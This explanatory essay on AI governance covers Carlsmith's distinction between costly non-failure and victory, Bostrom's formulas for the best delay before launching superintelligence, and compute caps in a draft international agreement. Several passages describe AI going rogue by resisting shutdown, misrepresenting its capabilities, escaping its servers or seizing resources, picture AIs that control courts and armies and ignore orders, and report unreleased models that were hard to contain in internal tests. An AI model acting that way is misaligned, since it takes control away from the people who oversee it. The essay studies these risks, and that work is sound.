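# Costly non-failure and victory: can AI governance last if it secures safety but not the benefits?

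## Safety with and without the benefits of AI

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. Many researchers, including some who work at those companies, worry that people could lose control of such systems, and some of them want governments to slow the work down or stop it. But a superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure diseases, end poverty and speed up science, and a world that never builds one may miss out on these benefits.

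In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith calls it failure if humanity loses control of AI, "costly non-failure" if humanity keeps control but gives up some or all of the main benefits of superintelligence, and "victory" if it keeps control and gets the benefits. He prefers victory but thinks people should accept costly non-failure if they have to. He only briefly raises the question of whether costly non-failure can last. That question matters because a ban that holds for five years and then collapses may leave people no safer than before.

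Carlsmith has a stake in this debate because he works at Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, on the "constitution" for Claude's character and conduct. Forethought's short profile, *Joe Carlsmith*, also lists a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. He wrote the 2025 essay before he took the job at Anthropic, and announced his move there from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in November 2025. His longest piece on slowing AI, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), came after the move, and in it he says that he speaks for himself and not for his employer.

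### Two goals

Carlsmith builds his definitions on two goals, which he calls Safety and Benefits.

Safety, in his usage, means only avoiding a loss of control. An AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its designer nor its user intended. It might resist shutdown, misrepresent what it can do, escape from the computers it runs on or acquire resources without permission. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which this behavior is so widespread, and people fail so badly to correct it, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. This could also happen if many AIs with different aims went rogue separately and ended up with all the power between them, even while fighting and trading with each other.

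Many bad outcomes fall outside this definition. If a dictator orders an AI general to invade a neighbouring country and it obeys, nobody has lost control in Carlsmith's sense. The same goes for a cult that deliberately builds an AI to destroy the world, and for a society that freely hands most of its decisions to machines. So a government could achieve Safety and still face AI-enabled terrorism or tyranny.

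Benefits means access to the main good things that a superintelligence could do if it tried and if people let it. The word "main" makes this a rough standard, so a society that gains access to comparable benefits by another route also meets it. Access only requires that people could have the benefits, whether or not they use them. A country with a safe superintelligence that never uses it to cure cancer has still achieved Benefits, and so has a totalitarian regime that uses its superintelligence mostly for bad ends. Carlsmith accepts the odd consequence that a "victory" can be bad overall.

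Costly non-failure ranges from a world that freezes AI where it is now to one that gets a fair amount of the benefits but falls well short of the main ones. Carlsmith treats a long delay as a loss of the same kind.

Carlsmith uses "transition benefits" to mean help from advanced AI in making the arrival of still more advanced AI safer and wiser, as distinct from benefits like curing cancer. A safe superintelligence could design the next generation of systems, or report that it can't make them safe. It could also help governments coordinate, help deal with reckless actors, and advise on hard ethical choices. Carlsmith says these benefits matter most to him, and that AI well short of superintelligence might be enough to provide many of them.

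The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes a September 2026 executive order that rebrands AI across US federal agencies. American official documents may therefore use "Super Intelligence" to refer to ordinary software, whereas Carlsmith uses "superintelligence" in a much narrower sense.

### Avoiding, handling and solving

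In the introduction to his essay series, Carlsmith describes the alignment problem as getting safe access to the benefits of superintelligent agents when such agents might go rogue and companies and states have reasons to hurry. An agent here is an AI that makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of goals. He distinguishes three ways of not failing at this problem.

People *avoid* the problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents and keep control of them, but can't safely use most of the agents' abilities. They *solve* it if they build the agents and can safely get their best work. Combining each of these with each of the two acceptable outcomes gives six cases, five of which are possible.

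| | Costly non-failure | Victory |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding** | A worldwide ban holds, and nobody finds another route to the benefits | Large numbers of fast AI agents, only somewhat smarter than people, do the scientific work |
| **Handling** | The builders lock a superintelligence in a secure box and never interact with it | A superintelligence does mathematics only, while enhanced humans and less dangerous AI do the rest |
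| **Solving** | Impossible by definition | Superintelligent assistants work on medicine, science and the safety of the next AI systems |

The table doesn't include failure. An example of failure would be a society that has let AIs run its companies, courts and armies, then finds that they ignore its orders and it can't take the power back.

The right-hand column shows that victory doesn't require anyone to build a superintelligent agent. Carlsmith's other routes include AI that doesn't act as an agent, agents with narrow or uneven abilities, agents with only short-term goals, and enhanced human thinking, for instance through emulating human brains on computers. These routes may be slower or more expensive, but for some purposes that might not matter much. If the bottleneck in curing cancer is the time that experiments take, a superintelligence may not find a cure much sooner than a fast AI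 slightly better than a human scientist. How widely this applies is an empirical question, and in his 2026 essay Carlsmith guesses that the trade-offs will be more severe than supporters of "tool AI" (capable AI without general autonomy) tend to hope.

The present world belongs in the top left cell because nobody has built a superintelligent agent, and nobody has the benefits of one. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that the two companies' strongest internal models were still not superintelligent. It also described a debate about keeping future frontier models inside the companies and giving outsiders access only through particular products. That would be something like handling, but applied before the models are superintelligent.

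### Keeping the frontier inside the safe range

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that adjust its internal settings until its answers improve. "Compute" is the computing power needed to train the model and to run it afterwards. People often count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Algorithmic progress means finding better methods, so that the same capability takes less compute. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* attributes AI progress to more compute, better algorithms and larger, higher-quality datasets. Compute is the easiest of these to control for anyone who wants to slow AI down, since advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers and big data centres are hard to hide, while better methods are much harder to monitor.

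In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith offers a simple model of what it takes to stay safe while all this moves. Each developer has a *capability frontier*, the most powerful AI that it has built or deployed so far. It also has a *safety range*, which runs up to the most powerful AI that it could build and deploy safely. The main task is to keep the first inside the second. In symbols, if F is a developer's frontier and S is the top of its safety range, then

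F ≤ S, for every developer, at all times.

The word "every" makes the condition demanding. Even if one careful company satisfies it for itself indefinitely, a reckless competitor can still break it for everyone.

Carlsmith names three things that help. *Safety progress* raises S, for example through better ways of shaping an AI's motivations or limiting what it can do. Through *risk evaluation*, people learn where F and S are, and where the next training run would put F. *Capability restraint* holds F back by slowing, steering or stopping the development of more capable AI. He compares the situation to an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress), a weak flashlight (risk evaluation) and the ability to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint).

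In the model, to reach superintelligence safely, people must raise S until it includes superintelligence, and hold F down in the meantime. This restraint is temporary if S keeps rising, but if S gets stuck below superintelligence, people have to hold F down indefinitely against everyone who would like to raise it. A costly non-failure in which people also give up on safety research requires this indefinite restraint.

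Carlsmith admits that the picture is very simplified. It reduces capability to one quantity and safety to one line, though the probability of trouble and the degree of harm both vary. People also disagree about where the line is, and someone who thinks AI is safe by default might not draw one at all.

Some evidence suggests that the line is close. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. If they are right, F has already passed S at the two leading companies, at least for harms smaller than a full loss of control. The accounts are anonymous, and some of the insiders think the problem is fixable. But Anthropic did not dispute the basic worry in its reply. A spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which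 fits Carlsmith's decision to count unreleased systems as well as released ones.

Companies have also begun to practise capability restraint on a small scale. Fortune (2026) reported on an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if needed. In November Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first big stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay is substantial for one company in a race, but far shorter than the periods that a costly non-failure would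 have to cover.

### Can safety without the benefits last?

In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith observes that the world already has Safety without Benefits but still faces the threat of losing control of AI. Anyone who proposes to continue this way therefore has to explain why it will keep working. One of the benefits they would give up is help in staying safe later, since a well-behaved superintelligence could improve both the technical work and the politics.

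Carlsmith states the problem more sharply in earlier notes under the same title (2024), which he later reworked into the essay. If people avoid building superintelligent agents for now, either they prevent anyone from ever building them, or the world at some point moves on to living with such agents or to failing. Handling has a similar weakness, because a society that keeps its superintelligence in a box may find that it needed the benefits to keep the arrangement going.

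This argument is strongest against a costly non-failure that gives up all the benefits of AI. It is weaker against one that gives up the cures and the growth but keeps the transition benefits. On Carlsmith's account that combination is possible, because AI short of superintelligence might do much of the safety work. A regime that used such systems to work on alignment would give up a great deal of wealth and health but keep its main way out of costly non-failure. It would also have to accept the risks of fairly powerful AI.

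Carlsmith's definition of victory also doesn't require safety to be permanent, or even to last a few decades. A company could gain safe access to superintelligence when a rogue AI is already loose, or when more reckless rivals hold most of the power. By his definition, that company has solved the alignment problem, even though everyone may lose control the following year. He chose this definition deliberately, because demanding permanent safety strikes him as trying to control the future too tightly, and he expects people with superintelligent help to be better able to handle later problems.

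Some readers of the 2024 notes thought this too relaxed. One LessWrong commenter on *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* asks what would stop somebody else from building a "wild" superintelligence once a tame one exists, and concludes that either a human regime or a tame superintelligence would have to police all AI forever. Another argues that if many people control powerful AI, and can improve it and hide what they are doing, the most vicious of them will eventually win. Both replies are only sketches, and both assume that attackers will outpace defenders who also have superintelligence. Still, they show that victory, like costly non-failure, would need lasting enforcement, though victory would bring better help with it.

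By 2026 Carlsmith had taken a clearer position. In a note to the restraint essay, he treats a global pause and a focus on tool AI as ways of avoiding the problem, and says that neither seems suited to be a fully permanent approach. He sees them as "way-stations", partly because permanent restraint needs permanent, restrictive efforts that are hard to keep up and may themselves be dangerous, and partly because of the lost benefits, a loss he thinks "could be catastrophic if made fully permanent". Elsewhere in the essay he says that never developing superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that people won't have that option in practice because some development will get past their restraints. He is more hopeful about restraint for a few years than for decades.

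A reader of the *Paths and waystations* essay suggested a companion term, "endgame", for the point at which the danger that AI will destroy humanity's future is too small to matter and will stay that small, either for good or at least until people have had time to plan carefully what comes next. Carlsmith considers a pause a waystation, not an endgame. Someone who thinks a ban could hold for a century might disagree, since the definition only requires the danger to stay small until people have had time to plan.

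How much this matters depends on how long restraint has to last, and informed people disagree widely about that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He rejects not building at all, partly because it "deprives humanity of benefits", and believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an international deal. These are judgements about how hard alignment is, and nobody has a measurement that would settle them. If Amodei is right, restraint has to last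 about one American presidential term at most, whereas if Lifland is right, it has to survive several changes of government in several countries and a lot of algorithmic progress.

### Three meanings of "sustainable"

People can mean different things when they say that a halt on AI is or isn't sustainable, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support another.

People who say a halt on AI development can last may mean one of three things. The first is that it is technically enforceable. The people who run it can find and stop anyone who breaks the rules, and can keep doing so as chips spread and methods improve. The second is that it is politically stable, so that governments, voters and companies keep supporting it through elections, lobbying and international crises. The third is that it is worth continuing, because the safety gained from another year of restraint still outweighs the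 lives lost, the progress forgone and the exposure to other dangers.

A halt can pass any two of these tests and fail the third. Inspectors might be able to locate every large data centre on Earth, and the halt might still be doing good, but a newly elected government could pull out of the agreement. Carlsmith mentions changes of political leadership as one reason to doubt that restraint could last for decades. Or everybody might support the halt, with good reason, but a small group could train a dangerous system on fewer chips than the rules cover, because algorithms have improved since negotiators wrote them. Finally, the halt might be popular and fully enforced, but stay in place out of habit after researchers have learned how to build superintelligence safely, while people die of diseases that AI could have cured. Carlsmith has this last mistake in mind when he warns against demanding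 something like formal proof of safety before lifting a pause.

Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet. To be highly confident that no secret group anywhere is improving its algorithms, governments would need a degree of surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself". That surveillance would make the halt easier to enforce, but it would also add to the burden of maintaining the halt and give voters a new reason to oppose it. Allowing safety research and some useful AI has roughly the opposite effect. Restraint then means giving up less and is easier to defend in public, but inspectors have more activity to check and cheats have more ways to hide.

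## What delay costs and when it is worth paying

Deciding whether to extend a halt means weighing the safety gained from another year against the lives lost and other risks run in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify this tradeoff. Bostrom is best known for warning about human extinction, but here he considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares humanity to a heart patient who may die in surgery, will certainly die without it, and must decide whether to wait for a better surgeon.

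### Launching now or never

Suppose that people can either launch a superintelligence today or never build one. Bostrom gives the average living person 40 more years without it. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which works out at roughly 1,400 more years. If it fails, everybody dies immediately. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

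(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general form uses death rates. Someone who faces the same chance m of dying every year can expect to live 1/m more years. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Launching then wins if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which rearranges to

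x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

If life after launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. But if superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life without changing its quality, the threshold drops to 33%. The 97% figure therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption about lifespans.

In this formula, x is the chance that everyone dies, which is narrower than loss of control because people could survive but be powerless. Since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%. Someone who also objects to living under machine rule would draw the opposite conclusion.

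### The price of one more year

Most people who want a halt hope that waiting will make superintelligence safer, so the more useful calculation lets them choose a date. Let p(t) be the chance that a launch t years from now kills everyone. A person alive today can then expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁ years.

The first term counts the years before launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at launch, e^(−m₀t), by the chance that the launch works and the long life that follows. Differentiating E(t) shows that a longer wait still raises life expectancy as long as

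the yearly fall in p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁.

The left side is the safety gained by waiting another year. On the right, m₀ is the chance of dying during that year. It is multiplied by 1 − p because someone who dies then misses the long life only if the launch would have worked. m₁ is subtracted because the year spent waiting is itself a year of life, worth about 1/1,400 of the long life.

In his Appendix A, Bostrom assumes that p falls by the same fraction every year, so that p(t) = p₀e^(−rt). The yearly fall is then rp, and waiting pays until p reaches (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Solving for the date gives exactly his formula:

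t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the logarithm comes out negative, the best date is today.

If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, then r = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105. Bostrom uses m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. At the start, waiting a year takes about 5 percentage points off the risk and gives up about 1.2, so it is well worth waiting. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is just under 19%. Waiting another year would then take only about 2 points off the risk and give up about 2. The loss is larger than at the start because a launch has become more likely to succeed.

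In this example, launching at once gives 700 expected years, launching at the best moment gives about 910, and never launching gives 40. Waiting 20 years is longer than ideal but still gives about 810, and any delay of up to about 27 years is better than launching today. So on these assumptions, a halt that lasts a decade too long is a much smaller mistake than a permanent one.

The table of best delays in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also lists 9.4 years for this case. Another entry looks like a mistake. For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, the table lists 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, but the formula gives about 31.

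### Which death rate?

Carlsmith thinks 2.5% a year is too high, and "importantly so". He estimates 0.75%, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, though he says he hasn't fully tracked down why the two estimates differ. At 0.75%, the best delay in the example is about 20 years, and the risk at launch is 6%.

The gap comes from treating the death rate as constant. Bostrom uses a rate that gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but that rate would mean 200 million deaths in the coming year, while his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million. Carlsmith's rate matches the number of deaths this year, but if it stayed constant, the average person would live another 133 years.

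The calculation counts only people who are alive now, so their death rate will rise as they age, from about 0.75% towards 2.5% and eventually past it. Carlsmith's figure is therefore probably closer for delays of about a decade. The rule depends only on the death rate at the time of the decision, so if that rate had reached 1.25%, the best delay would be about 15 years.

People's interests also conflict in ways that an average doesn't show. A frail person with a 5% chance of dying each year should want to launch after about four years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that superintelligence is assumed to bring, so for now any fall in p makes it worth waiting another year. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should move faster.

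Bostrom says that if people became confident that a treatment developed without superintelligence would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them could expect to live to see the launch. He gives no probability for such a treatment, although existing AI might help to find one. Waiting would do much less harm in a costly non-failure where the regime gave up superintelligence but made real progress on ageing.

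### When the risk stops falling

The rule depends much more on how fast the risk falls than on how high it is. If p stops falling, the left side is zero, and waiting is better only if m₀(1 − p) is less than m₁. This is the same as p being above 1 − m₁/m₀, the 97% threshold from before, so people should launch at once if p is below 97% and never launch if it is above.

In this model, a halt with no prospect of further safety progress is worth either ending now or keeping forever, but never continuing for just a few more years. This is a difficulty for a costly non-failure that also gives up on safety research. It doesn't apply to a temporary stall, because people who expect a breakthrough in five years can weigh its benefits against the harm from all five years of delay.

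The 97% threshold for "never" also drops if people care less about years in the far future than about the next few, as many do. Economists represent this preference with a discount rate. A rate of 3% a year makes most of those 1,400 years count for very little. The table applies several assumptions to the same example, in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The last column gives the level of risk above which people should never launch if the risk stops falling.

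| Assumption | Best delay | Risk at launch | Never launch if stuck above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic case | 9.4 years | 19% | 97% |
| Carlsmith's death rate of 0.75% | 20.1 years | 6% | 90% |
| Only 20 extra years of life | 19.5 years | 6% | 33% |
| 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% | 44% |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% | 72% |

If someone discounts the future at 3%, expects life after launch to be longer but no better, and thinks the risk will stay at 50%, they should want a permanent ban, even for purely selfish reasons.

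Very slow progress has a similar effect. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the same discounting, the best delay is 76 years if an 80% risk falls by 1% a year. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, the best delay is 612 years, which amounts to never launching because practically everyone now alive would be dead by then.

Bostrom's main finding is that the best delay is modest under most combinations of assumptions. But Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose proposal for a worldwide ban he criticises, think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If they also expect slow progress on safety, very long halts come out best in his tables under their assumptions. The dispute is then mostly about how dangerous the technology is and how quickly that can change, which his calculations can't determine.

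### Pausing late

A steady rate of safety progress is a strong assumption. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help with safety work. In his more elaborate model, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after that point, by 25% a year for the next year, by 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and by 2% a year from then on. The risk falls by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

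His advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing before deploying it widely. If such a system is five years away, the risk today is 50%, and safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people could also speed up the earlier stage, he finds that they should skip the five years, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule. These results assume a 3% discount rate, life that is twice as good after launch, and some aversion to risk.

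Many of the best pauses in his results last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, exactly the points at which he assumes progress slows. The advice to pause late therefore follows largely from his guess about when safety research will be most productive. The guess is reasonable, since it is hard to test a machine that doesn't exist, but no data support the particular numbers.

The model also places the danger at launch. But if an unreleased system is already hard to contain, as Mills's sources described, the late pause is itself dangerous. Bostrom tries a version in which the yearly death rate doubles to 5% during the pause, and finds that this shortens the best pause only modestly. He thinks a greater rise in danger would matter more.

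In another version, nobody knows the true risk, and developers run a test each time safety work has removed another fifth of it. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails such a test 30% of the time. The best policy is then to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they don't. If the system exists today and safety later improves by 5% a year, the average wait under this policy is 1.4 years for a system whose true risk is 1%, and 8.9 years for one whose true risk is 99%. Bostrom stresses that testing is valuable only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

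He also warns that real pauses may go wrong in ways his equations leave out. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. A pause could also shift the work to militaries or less scrupulous developers. He therefore says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Civilisation as a whole

All of this leaves out people not yet born. Carlsmith calls that omission morally glaring and makes a similar comparison for civilisation. He estimates that causes other than AI, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, have about a 0.1% chance per year of producing an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. That is roughly 10% over a century, rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6%.

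Write h for this yearly risk, and suppose that a safe superintelligence would remove it. The chance that civilisation survives the wait and then the launch is e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t)), and it keeps rising as long as

the yearly fall in p > h(1 − p).

This is the earlier rule with h in place of m₀ and m₁ set to zero. An earlier model by Binder (2021) has the same structure. With h = 0.1%, and the risk again starting at 50% and falling by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 38 years and the risk at launch is a little under 1%. If the aim is to look after civilisation, the same technical problem justifies waiting about four times as long as in Bostrom's basic case.

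Carlsmith estimates that delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, but he doesn't calculate a best date. He thinks this reduction is quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He is considering an ideal halt that works everywhere and that people can end sensibly. He worries most that the world might become more dangerous in the meantime, for instance if AI makes it easier to build biological weapons. If h rose to 1% a year, the best delay in the example would drop from 38 years to about 17.

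A low risk from AI can also be a reason to stop waiting. When p has fallen to 1% and h is 0.1%, another year of delay is worth it only if it removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. Carlsmith criticises advocates who would support a halt when the risk is 1% or less without asking how fast it is falling.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses a cruder standard, the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this the "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%, arguing that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström points out that companies release one model after another. If each had a 2% chance of ending the world, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The formulas above have the same weakness because they treat launch as a single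 event. If capabilities advance in many steps, the acceptable risk has to cover all of them together.

Economists have modeled this trade-off and reached different conclusions. According to Bostrom's review, Jones (2016) argued that richer societies value safety more and may do best to restrain growth. Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technology but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In his model, faster growth can improve the odds of long-run survival by shortening this period, even if it temporarily raises the danger. In a later model by Jones (2024), a planner decides how long to run an AI that boosts growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends largely on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people, and if the AI also reduces death rates, the planner should accept much more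 risk. For a halt on AI, the central disagreement is whether safety comes mainly from time spent on research or from getting richer.

### Permanent stagnation

If the background risk from other causes stays constant, controlling AI is not enough to make a halt permanently safe. At 0.1% a year, civilisation would have an even chance of meeting some other existential catastrophe within about 700 years. People might reduce that risk by other means, and Carlsmith notes that AI tools short of superintelligence could help. He also doubts that superintelligence would make the world safe straight away, since it could bring new threats. If superintelligence only halved the other existential risks, and the risk from launching it stayed above 50%, a civilisation that wanted to last as long as possible should never launch it.

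People would also lose more than their lives if the delay became permanent. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. In this scenario, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the point at which it has developed most of the useful technology that is possible. A costly non-failure that lasted forever, with no other route to comparable abilities, would fit this description even if everyone lived comfortably. People who don't think humanity has to fulfil some technological potential may reject the label, but they would still have to accept the lost lives and the background risk.

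Bostrom recalls his 2003 argument that even very long delays can be best for future generations if they make an existential catastrophe less likely. A civilisation can wait centuries, even though the people alive today can't, provided it eventually moves on. Giving weight to future generations is therefore a reason to accept a much longer halt, but also to insist that it can end.

A temporary halt could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who sincerely means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. Even leaders who don't procrastinate could keep extending a halt. They will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they may always have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and their successors will then have the same reasons. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, and worries more about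 a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion. But a halt strong enough to last is likely to need a body of that kind.

### Is a longer life expectancy enough?

Maximising average life expectancy can give strange results. One commenter on the paper noticed a footnote that lets p stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, as well as the chance that everyone does. If someone could kill 97% of people today for certain and give each survivor 1,400 more years, average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. The deal is therefore worth taking under the now-or-never formula, though almost everyone would find it monstrous. The commenter adds that the original gamble is even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it risks extinction, whereas a surviving 3% could rebuild.

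Bostrom replied that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that life expectancy rises under the stated assumptions. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to continue, and that the lottery would give the survivors and the dead very unequal lives. These are fair distinctions, but the commenter's point still applies to the later models, though the risks are lower. In the basic worked example, launching at the best moment means accepting a 19% risk, which by the same reasoning corresponds to killing about 1.5 billion people. The formulas help compare launch dates, but they don't show that anyone is entitled to take the risk.

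The mathematician Häggström takes up this question of entitlement in *Full speed ahead!* He objects that the paper doesn't discuss consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. In the earlier paper, he admits that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't transfer easily. If everyone had a veto, no large project could go ahead, but without a veto some people bear risks they never accepted. He settles for democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue.

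Bostrom answered a similar complaint under the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still want somebody to work out the odds. That seems right, but it leaves open who the patient is. Consent is a problem for a long halt too, since people dying now may not agree to wait. Risking everyone's life is arguably worse than withholding a cure that doesn't exist yet, but a government that kept a halt going for decades would still need some continuing agreement from the people harmed by the delay.

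In the same discussion, Bostrom said that he sees the focus on existing people as one part of a more plausible view, not as the whole truth. He writes in his preface that an analysis of existential risk was originally part of the plan, and that it "might never get done". One commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim hope of immortality. Another doubted that most people care much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked directly. Even if most people do feel this way, it doesn't follow that one generation may gamble with the existence of all later ones.

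It is also unclear whether people value very long lives as much as the model requires. Häggström suspects that an average person offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse would think the question was crazy. Carlsmith observes that if the model described people's interests correctly, they ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives. They plainly aren't, and he isn't sure this is a mistake.

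One of Bostrom's two replies to this kind of doubt is to recalculate the best delay, using estimates from health economics and assuming that each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before. With discounting and a better life after launch, the best delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. But those estimates come from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether they hold for lives of a thousand years.

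He also considers the "full cup" view, that a life is more or less complete at about 70 and further years add little. On that view the best launch date would be significantly later, because the young could lose a full life and the old would have little to gain. He rejects this view because people may tire of old age due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a one-in-five chance of everyone dying, including their grandchildren, to live for another thousand years.

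## How limits on computing power work and how better algorithms weaken them

Bostrom's calculations assume that somebody can choose when to launch a superintelligence, which is possible only if nobody else launches one first. One way to secure that choice is a compute cap, a legal or agreed limit on the computing power that anyone may use in a training run, a cluster of chips or AI research. A cap weakens over time because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.

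### Why governments can control compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the supply chain for AI chips depended on a few companies in 2025. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90% of the most advanced processors for them. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominated the fast memory that AI chips also need. China has begun to build its own supply chain, so inspectors who watched only these companies would see most AI chips but miss some.

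Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips is easy to find because of its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so for now inspectors could probably find the sites that matter most.

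### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and which favours a worldwide halt. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition of states, and a technical body runs the controls day to day.

Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show inspectors their code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. Developers have published the weights (the internal settings that training produces) of many such models, and nobody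 can recall them.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would start slightly below the computing power used to train some strong models of mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it and they wanted a buffer against better methods.

The limit on chips follows from the limit on training. The draft uses Nvidia's H100 as its unit, and 16 of these cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full capacity, they would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Owners could keep clusters of up to 16 H100s without monitoring, but larger clusters would have to be in declared facilities open to inspection.

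Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters and submit a register of their locations, chip types and serial numbers, which it would update every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that countries couldn't hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

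Owners could still use their chips to run existing AI services, so inspectors would need to tell running a model from training one. They could install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check the results. They could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Chips that securely report their own use would make much of this easier, but Scher and colleagues expect them to need another two to five years of development.

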